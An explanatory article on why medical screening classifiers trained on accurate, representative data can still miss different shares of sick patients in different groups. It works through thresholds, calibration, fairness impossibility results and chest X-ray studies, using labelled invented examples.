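# Why accurate data can still give medical classifiers unequal miss rates, and what equalizing them costs

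## Screening classifiers, missed cases and what "unbiased data" means

A medical classifier is a computer program that uses measurements, such as an X-ray image or blood values, to estimate whether a patient has a particular disease. Developers build one by fitting a statistical model to the records of past patients, each labeled sick or healthy. Every classifier makes mistakes, and the worst is usually a missed case, in which a sick person is told they don't have the disease. A classifier may also miss a larger share of the sick patients in one group than in another, for instance a larger share of sick women than of sick men.

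A classifier can miss a larger share of cases in one group than in another even when every label is correct and the records mirror the patients it will serve. Faulty data can also cause this gap, as when the records understate the disease in one group or hardly include that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, show that if risk is spread differently across two groups, an algorithm that gets each person's risk right should be expected to have unequal error rates. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, reach a related conclusion about overall performance. They find that a model that does as well as possible for every group may still do better for some than for others, because the disease can be harder to recognize in some patients. A gap may harm people whatever its cause, but it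 doesn't prove on its own that the data were faulty.

### From measurements to a follow-up test

Screening means testing apparently healthy people for a disease. The British government's guide *NHS screening explained* compares the test to a sieve. Most people pass through. Those who remain are more likely to have the condition, but their positive result is not yet a diagnosis, so the screening provider offers them further tests.

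A classifier first turns a person's measurements, x, into a risk score, s(x), which is its data-based estimate of the probability that the person has the disease. It then flags the person for follow-up exactly when s(x) ≥ t, where t is a threshold that people choose.

Some breast screening already works along these lines. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which any scan above a preset risk score went to a consensus conference even if the radiologists had not flagged it.

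### Counting the errors

Suppose that 10,000 people attend screening and 400 of them have the disease. The classifier flags everyone with a risk score of 10% or more, with these (invented) results:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 960 | 1,280 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 8,640 | 8,720 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion table. The prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, is 400 out of 10,000, or 4%. The false-negative rate is the share of sick people the classifier fails to flag, 80 out of 400, or 20%. Medical papers more often report its complement, sensitivity, which is 80% here. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy people the classifier flags, 960 out of 9,600, or 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, 320 out of 1,280, or 25%.

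These fractions have different denominators and are useful to different people. Someone who has just received a letter asking them to come back wants to know the positive predictive value. Someone who wants to know what share of sick people the program misses needs the false-negative rate, which can't be computed until each person's true condition is known. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference as looking forward from the prediction or back from the outcome.

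Accuracy, the share of all people whom the classifier sorts correctly, is 8,960 out of 10,000, or 89.6%. It is a poor guide here because a program that flagged nobody would score 96%, by being right about all 9,600 healthy people, while missing every case. The rarer the disease, the higher such a program would score, and in screening disease is rare. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the first 80,033 participants of MASAI, radiologists working with the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 5.1 with standard reading. They recalled 2.2% of the women for further tests, so a little over a quarter of those recalled had cancer.

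Missed cases are also hard to count, because people whom screening clears get no follow-up test, though some return later with symptoms. Germany's mammography program found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even with two readers per scan. In the comparison of software versions mentioned above, the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had caught, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. A false-negative rate calculated only from the cancers that screening caught would therefore be too low.

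### What the threshold expresses

Take a person whose probability of disease is r. Flagging them brings a benefit B if they are sick, because doctors catch the disease earlier, and a harm C if they are healthy, because they go through a needless test. Flagging is worthwhile on average when r × B is at least (1 − r) × C, which rearranges to r ≥ C / (B + C). The right-hand side is the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, B must be nine times C. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, put the same point in a doctor's terms. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. (Net benefit, a common measure of a classifier's usefulness, weighs the two errors at this same rate.)

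The nine-to-one ratio of false alarms to cases found applies to people who only just reach the threshold. Among everyone flagged in the table above, the ratio is three to one, because many of them have risks well above 10%.

In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) use estimated harms to set a threshold for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is cancerous. They suppose that 95% of women with an undetected cancer would die or suffer severe illness, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is detected, so detection lowers this risk by 80 percentage points. Needless surgery causes serious complications in 5% of women with a benign tumor. The threshold is then 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%, which means accepting 16 unnecessary operations for each cancer found.

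Screening thresholds are low for the same reason. A missed cancer can be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads to some worry and another test. Wynants and colleagues observe that for severe illness a sensible threshold seldom exceeds 50%. How far below 50% it should be depends mostly on the follow-up. Vickers and colleagues think a threshold under 2 or 3% would be hard to justify for prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for a skin biopsy. But where waiting lists are long, false alarms delay treatment for people who need it, which is a reason to set the threshold higher. When researchers asked clinicians in several countries what threshold they would use for ADNEX, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%.

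The choice has a large effect on how many sick people the model misses. These are ADNEX's error rates at several thresholds, computed from the sensitivities and specificities that Wynants and colleagues report for women who already had a tumor, 41% of whom had cancer:

| Threshold | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2% | 39% |
| 10% | 3% | 30% |
| 20% | 7% | 20% |
| 31% | 12% | 15% |
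| 50% | 24% | 10% |

The 31% threshold gives the fewest total errors, but it would be the right choice only if a missed cancer were no worse than a needless operation. The model is the same in every row, so a false-negative rate, or a gap in that rate between two groups, is meaningful only at a stated threshold.

### Calibration and the best possible classifier

All of this assumes that a score of 10% means a 10% chance of disease. A classifier is calibrated if about x% of the people it gives a risk score of x% have the disease. Van Calster and colleagues checked ADNEX on 894 women and found 23% more cancers than its scores implied. It still ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.91. AUC is the probability that a random sick person gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but a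 10% threshold would no longer flag anybody. When the researchers corrected ADNEX's scores, the model missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and its accuracy fell, which is another reason to distrust accuracy as a measure.

Scores can be calibrated overall but not within groups, if they run too high in one group and too low in another. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that scores are useful. In the invented example, a program that gave all 10,000 people a score of 4% would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Similarly, Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank that scores applicants by neighborhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, can have calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy people.

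The Bayes-optimal classifier is the best classifier that anyone could build from a given set of measurements, even with unlimited data and a perfect model. For every possible combination of measurements, it gives the exact share of people with that combination who are sick, but it still makes mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 people have identical measurements and 30 of them are sick. The correct score for all 1,000 is 3%, so at a 10% threshold the classifier flags none of them and misses the 30 who are sick. Statisticians call this remaining error irreducible because even a million more records of the same measurements would not remove it. It is irreducible only for those measurements, and a further test might well distinguish the 30 from the other 970.

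### Two conditions for unbiased data

"Unbiased data" here means correctly labeled data from a representative sample. Correct labels record each patient's true disease status. In a representative sample, combinations of measurements, disease status and group membership occur in the same proportions as among the patients the classifier will serve, apart from chance variation. Groups may still differ in size, in how prone they are to the disease, and in how easily it can be detected.

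The first condition rules out label bias, which is systematic error in the recorded diagnoses, such as doctors underdiagnosing one group. Random error is less damaging. Petersen and colleagues explain that if mistakes are purely random within a group, a model can still learn the right boundary between sick and healthy, although it will need more data and will look worse in testing than it is. Systematic error shifts the boundary the model learns, and testing will not reveal the error if the test records contain it too. This is a problem because medical labels are often faulty.

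Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested eleven pairings of a medical image dataset with a patient attribute such as sex or age. For each pairing, they relabeled a random quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained classifiers on the altered data and tested them against the original labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the images held little information about the patient's group. The model then had to use one rule for everybody, and it learned that rule mostly from correct records. When the images clearly showed the group, the model could learn a separate rule for the mislabeled group that included the labeling error, and its accuracy for that group tended to drop.

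Labels can also be accurate records of the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used program that chose patients for extra help by predicting their health care costs. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because less money goes to Black patients' care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, so the problem was using spending as a stand-in for need.

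Unrepresentative sampling breaks the second condition. Records from Boston may not suit patients in Indianapolis, an example from *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), and thirty-year-old records from Boston may not suit patients there today. This fault gets a great deal of attention, perhaps more than it deserves. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that introduced different faults into the training portions of seven datasets, two of them medical, and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. Removing members of the disadvantaged group, sometimes all of them, did less harm than the researchers had expected from the literature. Flipping that group's labels could do far more harm, especially when other features in the data revealed who belonged to the group.

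A representative sample can contain very few members of a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a representative sample of 10,000 records includes about 500 of its members, and at a prevalence of 4%, only about 20 of them have the disease. A model has to learn whatever is distinctive about the disease in that group from those 20 cases. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* counts this scarcity as a form of bias, but data this scarce can still be unbiased under the two conditions above.

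Jones and Glocker define "unbiased" even more strictly. They divide the information in a medical image into signs that the disease causes and signs that only reveal the patient's group, and they call data unbiased if the second kind adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the first. A real difference in prevalence usually violates this condition, because knowing the group then helps to predict who is sick. A difference in how the disease looks can also violate it, for example when clinics in one area refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of illness than clinics elsewhere. Under the two-condition definition, both kinds of data still count as unbiased, provided that the diagnoses are right and the sample matches the patients. If a disease is more common in one group, or harder to see in that group, accurate records will include that difference, and so will the scores of a classifier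 that fits them well.

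## How one threshold misses different shares of two groups

Suppose that a classifier's risk scores are exactly right in every group. It still misses every sick person whose score is below the threshold. The number of missed cases to expect in a group is therefore the sum of the risks of everyone below the threshold. The number of cases to expect is the sum of everyone's risk. Dividing one by the other gives the false-negative rate:

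false-negative rate = (sum of risk below the threshold) / (sum of all risk in the group)

The false-positive rate is calculated the same way, using each person's chance of being healthy, 1 − r, instead of their risk, r. It is the sum of 1 − r over everyone at or above the threshold, divided by the same sum over the whole group.

With the threshold fixed, two groups have the same false-negative rate only if the same share of each group's total risk lies below it, and there is no general reason to expect that. A group's average risk equals its prevalence, so groups with different prevalence must have different distributions of risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that how risk is distributed around that average depends on how well the measurements predict the disease. Informative measurements push most people's scores toward 0% or 100%, while weak ones leave most scores close to the average.

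### Groups A and B

Two invented groups, A and B, show how large the effect can be. Each has 10,000 people and a prevalence of 5%, and the threshold is 10% for everyone. In A, 1,000 people have a 41% risk and 9,000 have a 1% risk. In B, 1,000 people have a 23% risk and 9,000 have a 3% risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among the 1,000 people at higher risk | 410 | 230 |
| Cases among the 9,000 people at lower risk | 90 | 270 |
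| All cases | 500 | 500 |
| People flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False-negative rate | 90 / 500 = 18% | 270 / 500 = 54% |
| False-positive rate | 590 / 9,500 = 6.2% | 770 / 9,500 = 8.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 41% | 23% |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.69 |

The classifier misses three times as many sick people in B as in A, even though the disease is equally common in both groups, the classifier flags the same number of people in each, and every score is correct. It also applies the same threshold to everyone, so a member of A with a 3% risk would go unflagged too. The gap arises because the measurements separate the sick from the healthy less sharply in B, perhaps because the disease is harder to detect there. More than half of B's cases are among 9,000 people who all have the same low score.

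With the same scores, changing the threshold can change both the size of the gap and which group has the higher false-negative rate. Any threshold above 3% and up to 23% gives the rates in the table. At a threshold of 2%, the classifier flags everyone in B, so it misses no cases there, while A's false-negative rate stays at 18%. At 30%, it misses every case in B, and A's rate is still 18%.

### Diabetes screening in the United States

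The same thing happens with real risks, which don't fall into two clusters. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated the risk of type 2 diabetes for 18,000 people aged 18 to 70 who took part in a US government health survey between 2011 and 2018. Their model used age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. They set the threshold at 1.5% because earlier research suggests that people above that level usually benefit from a diabetes test.

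The labels were unusually good because the survey gave everyone a blood test, and the researchers combined its result with any earlier diagnosis by a doctor. Diagnoses alone would have been a poor record of who was sick, because doctors can only diagnose the people who come to see them. A model the researchers trained only on diagnoses underestimated the risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people.

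With the better labels, 93% of Asian, 90% of Hispanic, 88% of Black and 76% of White patients had a risk above the 1.5% threshold. The false-negative rate was 1.7% for White patients and under 0.1% for Asian patients. White patients' risks tend to be lower, so those below the threshold account for a larger share of the group's total risk.

Both rates are tiny because the threshold is so low that the model would flag about 85% of people for a test. A rate under 0.1% means the survey contained practically no missed Asian cases, so I am wary of reading much into the exact ratio of the two rates.

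The majority group has more missed cases here because its members are generally at lower risk.

### Infra-marginality

Economists found the same problem when they tested human decisions for discrimination, and they call it infra-marginality. Whether a rule treats two groups alike depends on how it treats people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold. But error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold. The margin is at 10% for both A and B, and the whole gap in miss rates comes from people with risks of 1%, 3%, 23% and 41%.

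A group's error rate can therefore change even if the classifier treats each person the same way. If another 10,000 members of group A were screened, all with a 1% risk, A would have 600 cases and the classifier would miss 190 of them. A's false-negative rate would rise from 18% to 32%, although the original 10,000 people would get the same results. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a similar example from criminal justice. If prosecutors began pursuing minor drug offenses in a Black community, many low-risk people would enter the system and courts would release them before trial. The false-positive rate for Black defendants would fall, even though the policy arguably harms that community.

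Error rates are also a poor guide to how good the predictions are. When Corbett-Davies and Goel predicted arrests for violent crime in a Florida county, the false-positive rate was much higher for Black defendants than for White ones, but the AUC was almost the same (0.76 and 0.75). The false-positive rates differed mainly because 21% of the Black defendants and 12% of the White ones were rearrested for violent crime.

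This argument supports using a single threshold, but it doesn't show that the scores are as good as they could be. For some tasks, a gap in error rates can indicate a flaw in the system. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention speech recognition systems that made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with White speakers. Nobody would expect one group's speech to be inherently harder to transcribe, so the gap probably comes from too few recordings of Black speakers. Disease risk is different because it often does vary between groups.

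"Infra-marginality" has a second meaning. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) uses it for the share of decisions that depart from a single threshold on true risk. By that measure the classifier for A and B has no infra-marginality, although its error rates clearly show infra-marginality in the older sense.

### Prevalence, predictive value and the two error rates

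A flag is also more often correct in group A, where 41% of flagged people are sick, than in group B, where 23% are. This percentage is the positive predictive value (PPV). *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives an equation that links PPV to prevalence (p), the false-negative rate (FNR) and the false-positive rate (FPR).

To derive it, take a group of N people. It has N × p sick members, of whom the classifier flags N × p × (1 − FNR). It has N × (1 − p) healthy members, of whom the classifier flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. For every sick person flagged there are (1 − PPV) / PPV healthy people flagged, so

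N × (1 − p) × FPR = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing both sides by N × (1 − p) gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

This gives 6.2% for A (0.05/0.95 × 0.59/0.41 × 0.82) and 8.1% for B (0.05/0.95 × 0.77/0.23 × 0.46), matching the table.

The equation follows from counting alone, so it holds for good and bad classifiers alike. It implies that if two groups have the same positive predictive value but different prevalence, they can't have both the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate. Suppose both groups have a positive predictive value of 25% and a false-negative rate of 20%. The false-positive rate must then be 12.6% in a group with 5% prevalence and 26.7% in a group with 10% prevalence.

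Chouldechova addressed a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to get a high-risk rating. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a rating with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates of some kind.

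The result still allows a screening classifier to have equal false-negative rates, as in the 25% example, provided that the false-positive rates differ. Calibration also does not guarantee the equal predictive values that the result assumes, as Chouldechova notes and as A and B illustrate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They consider three conditions:

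- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Sick people have the same average score in both groups.
- Healthy people have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal prevalence or prediction is perfect. Suppose sick people have the same average score, x, in both groups, and healthy people have the same average score, y. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its prevalence, p, so p = p × x + (1 − p) × y. This rearranges to p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x). Since x and y are the same for both groups, p must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and we can't divide by 1 − x. Every sick person then has a score of 100% and every healthy person a score of 0%.

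Kleinberg and colleagues also show that all three conditions can nearly hold only if the two groups have nearly equal prevalence or prediction is nearly perfect.

The three conditions can all hold when prevalence is equal, but equal prevalence doesn't guarantee them. A and B have equal prevalence, yet sick people's average score is 33.8% in A and 12.2% in B. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conditions can be met in the equal-prevalence case by giving everyone the same score, which is calibrated but useless for screening.

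### Does unequal prevalence force a gap?

These theorems still allow a good classifier to have equal error rates in some cases where a disease is more common in one group. Whether the rates differ depends partly on whether the model is given each patient's group.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of older people and 1% of younger people, and looks the same in both. The only measurement is a finding on a scan, which appears in 80% of sick people and 16% of healthy people of any age. The finding is five times as common among the sick as among the healthy, so its likelihood ratio is 5. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies a person's odds of having the disease by five. An older person's odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a risk of 36%. A younger person's odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, a risk of 5%.

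A group-blind model can't use age, so it gives everyone with the finding the same score, which is 22.5% if each age group has 10,000 people. At a 10% threshold, the model flags everyone with the finding. It misses 20% of the sick and flags 16% of the healthy in each group, although prevalence differs tenfold. Any group-blind model would have equal miss rates in the two groups at any threshold, as long as the disease looks the same in both, because sick people's measurements, and therefore their scores, would follow the same pattern.

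A group-aware model uses age and gets the risks right. At the same threshold it flags older people with the finding, whose risk is 36%, but not younger people with the finding, whose risk is 5%. Its false-negative rate is still 20% for older people, but for younger people it is 100%. (A graded measurement would give a less extreme result, since younger people with strong signs of disease would still reach the threshold.)

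In this example, the better-informed model creates the gap in miss rates. The group-blind model has equal error rates, but its score of 22.5% is too low for older people and too high for younger ones. Among younger people, it finds 80 cases but raises 1,584 false alarms, about 20 for each case found. A 10% threshold implies that finding one case justifies at most nine false alarms.

The example also shows that group-aware scores can sometimes give equal error rates. With a 4% threshold, the group-aware model would flag everyone with the finding, old or young. Its scores would be calibrated in each group, and its error rates would be equal. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, stress that no theorem rules out this combination. The impossibility results apply when both demands concern the scores or both concern the decisions, whereas here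 calibration concerns the scores and equal error rates concern the yes-or-no decisions based on them. However, according to *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), equalizing error rates will generally mean departing from the Bayes-optimal decisions.

Equal AUCs don't guarantee equal error rates either. Petersen and colleagues describe a model with perfectly accurate scores and the same AUC in two groups, whose average risks are one-third and two-thirds. Sick people's scores are still distributed differently in the two groups. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found a similar contrast in 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of two American hospitals, AUC did not differ significantly between racial groups in any model. False-positive rates at the shared threshold differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and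 54 at the other, but differences in false-negative rates were not significant at either.

### Causal structure and a weighted comparison

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out more generally when the best possible model will have equal error rates. They start from the direction of cause and effect. Some measurements record possible causes of a disease, such as body weight in the case of diabetes. Others record its effects, such as the shadow of a tumor on an X-ray. In each case, groups can differ in two basic ways:

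| Name | Measurements record | What differs between groups | Does the structure guarantee equal error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Causes | How common the risk factors are | No |
| Outcome shift | Causes | How much risk the same factors carry | No |
| Label shift | Effects | How common the disease is | Only if the model is group-blind |
| Presentation shift | Effects | How the disease looks | No |

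"Label shift" does not refer to faulty labels. Where the table has "no", the rates could still be equal by chance, but equality isn't guaranteed. The same is true when several of these differences occur together.

The scan example shows label shift. Groups A and B would show presentation shift if their scores came from signs of the disease, since prevalence is the same in both. The diabetes data seem to combine covariate and outcome shift, because age and weight are distributed differently across the groups, and risk at a given age and weight differs by race or ethnicity.

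Covariate shift is the only one of the four in which a group-blind model can be as good as a group-aware one, because a person's group adds no information about their risk once the model includes their risk factors. Error rates will usually still differ between the groups, because one group has more people with high-risk combinations of those factors.

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that equal performance across groups is an unreliable test of fairness, even when data are plentiful and representative. They assume that predicting accurately for every group serves fairness, and acknowledge that this assumption is open to dispute.

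They also propose a way to check whether a difference in risk distributions explains a gap in error rates. For each group, an evaluator reweights the whole population so that its risk scores have the same distribution as the group's, then compares the reweighted population's error rate with the group's own. If the two rates match, the group's mix of scores accounts for its error rate; if they don't, the same score must correspond to different actual risks in different groups.

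Suppose a model gives everyone a score of either 2% or 20%, and the threshold is 10%. In one group of 10,000 people, 2,000 have the higher score. In another group of the same size, only 1,000 do. If the scores are right, the false-negative rates are 29% and 47%. Reweighting the whole population so that one person in ten has the higher score also gives 47%, so the mix of scores fully explains the second group's rate. Now suppose people in the second group with a score of 2% really have a 4% risk. That group's false-negative rate rises to 64%, but the reweighted population's rises only to 58%. The remaining six points are a sign that the model underestimates risk in the second group.

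An evaluator can also match the groups on their measurements or on true disease status, depending on which causal structure seems plausible. In simulations, the comparisons generally behaved as the theory predicts. Pfohl and colleagues then tried them on US census survey data, whose true causal structure is unknown. When the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups. They explained less when the task was to predict who had public health insurance. For that task, giving the model a person's race or ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group.

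The method works only for groups whose scores overlap. A and B share no scores, so the population reweighted to resemble B would consist of B alone, and the two rates would match automatically. A more serious weakness is that a poor model can pass. If developers left out a blood test that would have revealed many of B's cases, the remaining scores could still be calibrated but closer to the average. Someone using the method would then attribute B's missed cases to its risk distribution, although a better model would have produced a different distribution and might have found many of them.

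## Harder detection, scarce examples and one model for two groups

Groups A and B had exact risk scores, so their gap in miss rates (18% against 54%) came entirely from what the measurements could reveal. Real models learn from a limited number of records, and their scores are partly wrong. A gap can then have several causes at once, each with its own remedy. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) separate these causes by splitting each group's error into irreducible error, misfit and variance.

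### The three parts of a group's error

In a thought experiment, 100 hospitals each draw a random sample of patients from the same population and train a model on it with the same software. All 100 models then score the same new patient.

Irreducible error, as before, is what would remain even if every hospital had the best possible classifier.

Misfit is the mistake that most of the hospitals share. It may occur because the software can only draw a straight line between sick and healthy patients, while the true boundary curves. Statisticians call misfit "bias", but it has nothing to do with prejudice or faulty records.

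Variance is the disagreement among the hospitals' models, which arises because each learned from different patients. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, give a real example from the COMPAS data on reoffending. They trained 100 models on different subsamples of the same records. All 100 predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but they split about evenly over another, so the prediction for that second defendant would depend on which model a court used.

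For risk scores, the three parts simply add up. Count a sick person as 1 and a healthy person as 0, and measure error as the squared difference between score and outcome. Among people whose true risk is r, the average error over all possible training samples is

average squared error = r × (1 − r) + (average score − r)² + variance of the scores

Suppose r is 20% and the hospitals' scores average 15%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Irreducible error is then 0.16, while misfit and variance are each 0.0025. A group's error is the average of its members' errors.

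Miss rates split in the same way, except that the parts carry weights, which can be negative. Take 1,000 people with a risk of 20%, of whom 200 are sick. At a 10% threshold the best decision is to flag them all. If 30 of the 100 models fail to do so, the majority is still right, and variance alone accounts for an average miss rate of 30%. If 70 models fail to flag them, the majority is wrong. Misfit then contributes 100%, and the 30 dissenting models bring the miss rate down to 70%, so here the disagreement helps. (Chen and colleagues define the best decision at a 50% threshold, but the arithmetic is the same at any other.)

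Write N for a group's irreducible error, M for its misfit and V for its variance. The gap between groups 1 and 2 is then the size of

(N₁ − N₂) + (M₁ − M₂) + (V₁ − V₂)

These differences can cancel each other out. If a disease is harder to detect in one group but that group has more records, the two groups may have the same error.

### Why unequal irreducible error rules out equal performance

Chen and colleagues derive a short proposition from this sum. If irreducible error differs between two groups, no model can have the same expected error in both unless it gets additional information or departs from the best possible classifier. For the proof, suppose that the errors are equal. The sum above is then zero, so

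N₁ − N₂ = (M₂ − M₁) + (V₂ − V₁)

The left side isn't zero, so the right side can't be either. The best possible classifier has no misfit and no variance, which would make the right side zero. A model with equal errors must therefore have misfit or variance in at least one group.

If "error" means the overall share of wrong decisions, at least one group is getting worse predictions than it could. Miss rates are harder to interpret, because a clinic can lower a group's miss rate below that of the best possible classifier by flagging people whose risk is under the threshold. The extra false alarms then outweigh the extra cases found.

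For this reason, Petersen and colleagues compare groups on overall measures such as AUC instead of miss rates. Most of the medical experiments below also use such measures, so they don't show how many cases a model would miss at a given threshold.

### What makes a disease harder to detect

Petersen and colleagues describe two broad reasons why irreducible error may differ between groups. One is that something disturbs the measurement more in one group. On a frontal chest X-ray, breast tissue lies over part of the lungs, and its shadow can hide disease or be mistaken for it, both by people and by software. According to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), this shadow often makes it harder to examine the base of the lungs effectively in women. Dense breast tissue can also make mammograms harder to read. Obesity lowers the quality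 of abdominal ultrasound and of muscle recordings taken through the skin.

The disturbance can come from where and when patients seek care, as well as from the body. If one group tends to use clinics with different equipment, or to arrive at a different stage of illness, its records may be less informative even when every diagnosis is right.

The other reason is that an unmeasured cause matters more in one group. Petersen and colleagues give the example of hormone levels, which fluctuate more in women and affect many diagnostic tasks. Suppose men with a high reading on some blood test have a 90% risk of disease. Women with a high reading have a 90% risk if a certain hormone is high and a 10% risk if it is low, and half of them are in each category. Without a hormone test, the best risk estimate for each of these women is 50%. Their irreducible squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for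 the men. With the hormone test, it would be 0.09 for both groups.

Age can have a similar effect, because older patients more often have several illnesses at once, and these can complicate a prediction.

### One model for two groups

Misfit and variance can differ between groups even if the disease is equally easy to detect in both. Training software usually minimizes the average error over all records, so a group with nine times as many records gets nine times the weight.

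Suppose a finding on a scan means a 4% risk of disease in a large group and a 30% risk in a small one. In the training data, 900 members of the large group have the finding, 36 of whom are sick, and 100 members of the small group have it, 30 of whom are sick. A model that can't tell the groups apart minimizes its average squared error by giving all 1,000 people a score of 6.6%. At a 10% threshold, it flags none of them. That is the right decision for the large group, but it misses 30 sick people in the small group, where the risk is three times the threshold. If the group sizes were reversed, the score would be 27.4% and the model would flag everyone.

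There is no such conflict if the same rule suits both groups. The model can then do well on a small group with few records, because it also learns the rule from everyone else's. If the groups need different rules, the model must be able to tell which group a patient belongs to and be flexible enough to learn both rules. Deep neural networks that read chest X-rays seem to meet these conditions, since the images clearly reveal a patient's sex. Petersen and colleagues warn that such a model may still not find the better solution, because training adjusts it step by step and may settle on a rule that mainly suits the majority.

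A separate rule for a small group is also based on few cases. In the earlier representative sample of 10,000 people, a group making up 5% of the population has about 20 cases and everyone else has about 380. If a sign of the disease appears in 80% of sick people in both groups, it will appear in 78 to 82% of the larger group's cases in about two-thirds of samples, but the corresponding range for the smaller group is 71 to 89%. What a flexible model learns about the disease in the small group will vary from sample to sample in the same way. When Chen and colleagues tried fitting a separate model for each group, error rates rose in both because neither model could learn from the other group's records.

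It would be a mistake to assume that the smallest group always fares worst. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested a model that predicts deaths in an American intensive care unit:

| Patients | Share of the data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| White | 71% | 0.89 |
| Black | 9% | 0.86 |
| Hispanic | 3% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 2% | 0.91 |

The high figures for the two smallest groups may be due to chance. Roller and colleagues found no significant difference in the model's performance between White patients and either group, but the model performed significantly better for White patients than for Black patients.

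The smaller group doesn't always have the greatest variance, either. Cooper and colleagues found that models predicting income from US census data were less stable for men than for women, although two-thirds of the people in the data were men. More of the men may have been borderline cases, since 30% of them had high incomes, compared with about 10% of the women.

### Chest X-rays of men and women

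*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the make-up of the training data matters. The researchers used 112,120 chest X-rays from the public NIH collection, labeled for 14 diseases, and trained models on sets in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images came from women. They kept the total number of images the same, with equal numbers of cases of each disease in men and women. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data and checked the results with a second collection, CheXpert, and two other kinds of neural network.

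Models did consistently worse on a sex that was missing from their training data. When a sex made up only a quarter of the training images, the average AUC for that sex was still significantly lower than when it made up half. Models trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well for each sex as models trained on that sex alone, although they had half as many images of that sex to train on.

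Training on more images of women removed only part of their disadvantage. Petersen and colleagues point out that even models trained only on women did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse) and pleural thickening (a thickening of the lung's lining). A shortage of women in the data can't explain that. The researchers suggested breast tissue as a possible cause.

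In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023), Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues tested this explanation. They took one X-ray per patient from the NIH and CheXpert datasets, trained models on sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women, and tested them on equal numbers of men and women. Whatever the training mix, pneumothorax models did better on men in the NIH data and on women in CheXpert. If women's bodies made pneumothorax harder to see, the models should have done worse on women in both datasets.

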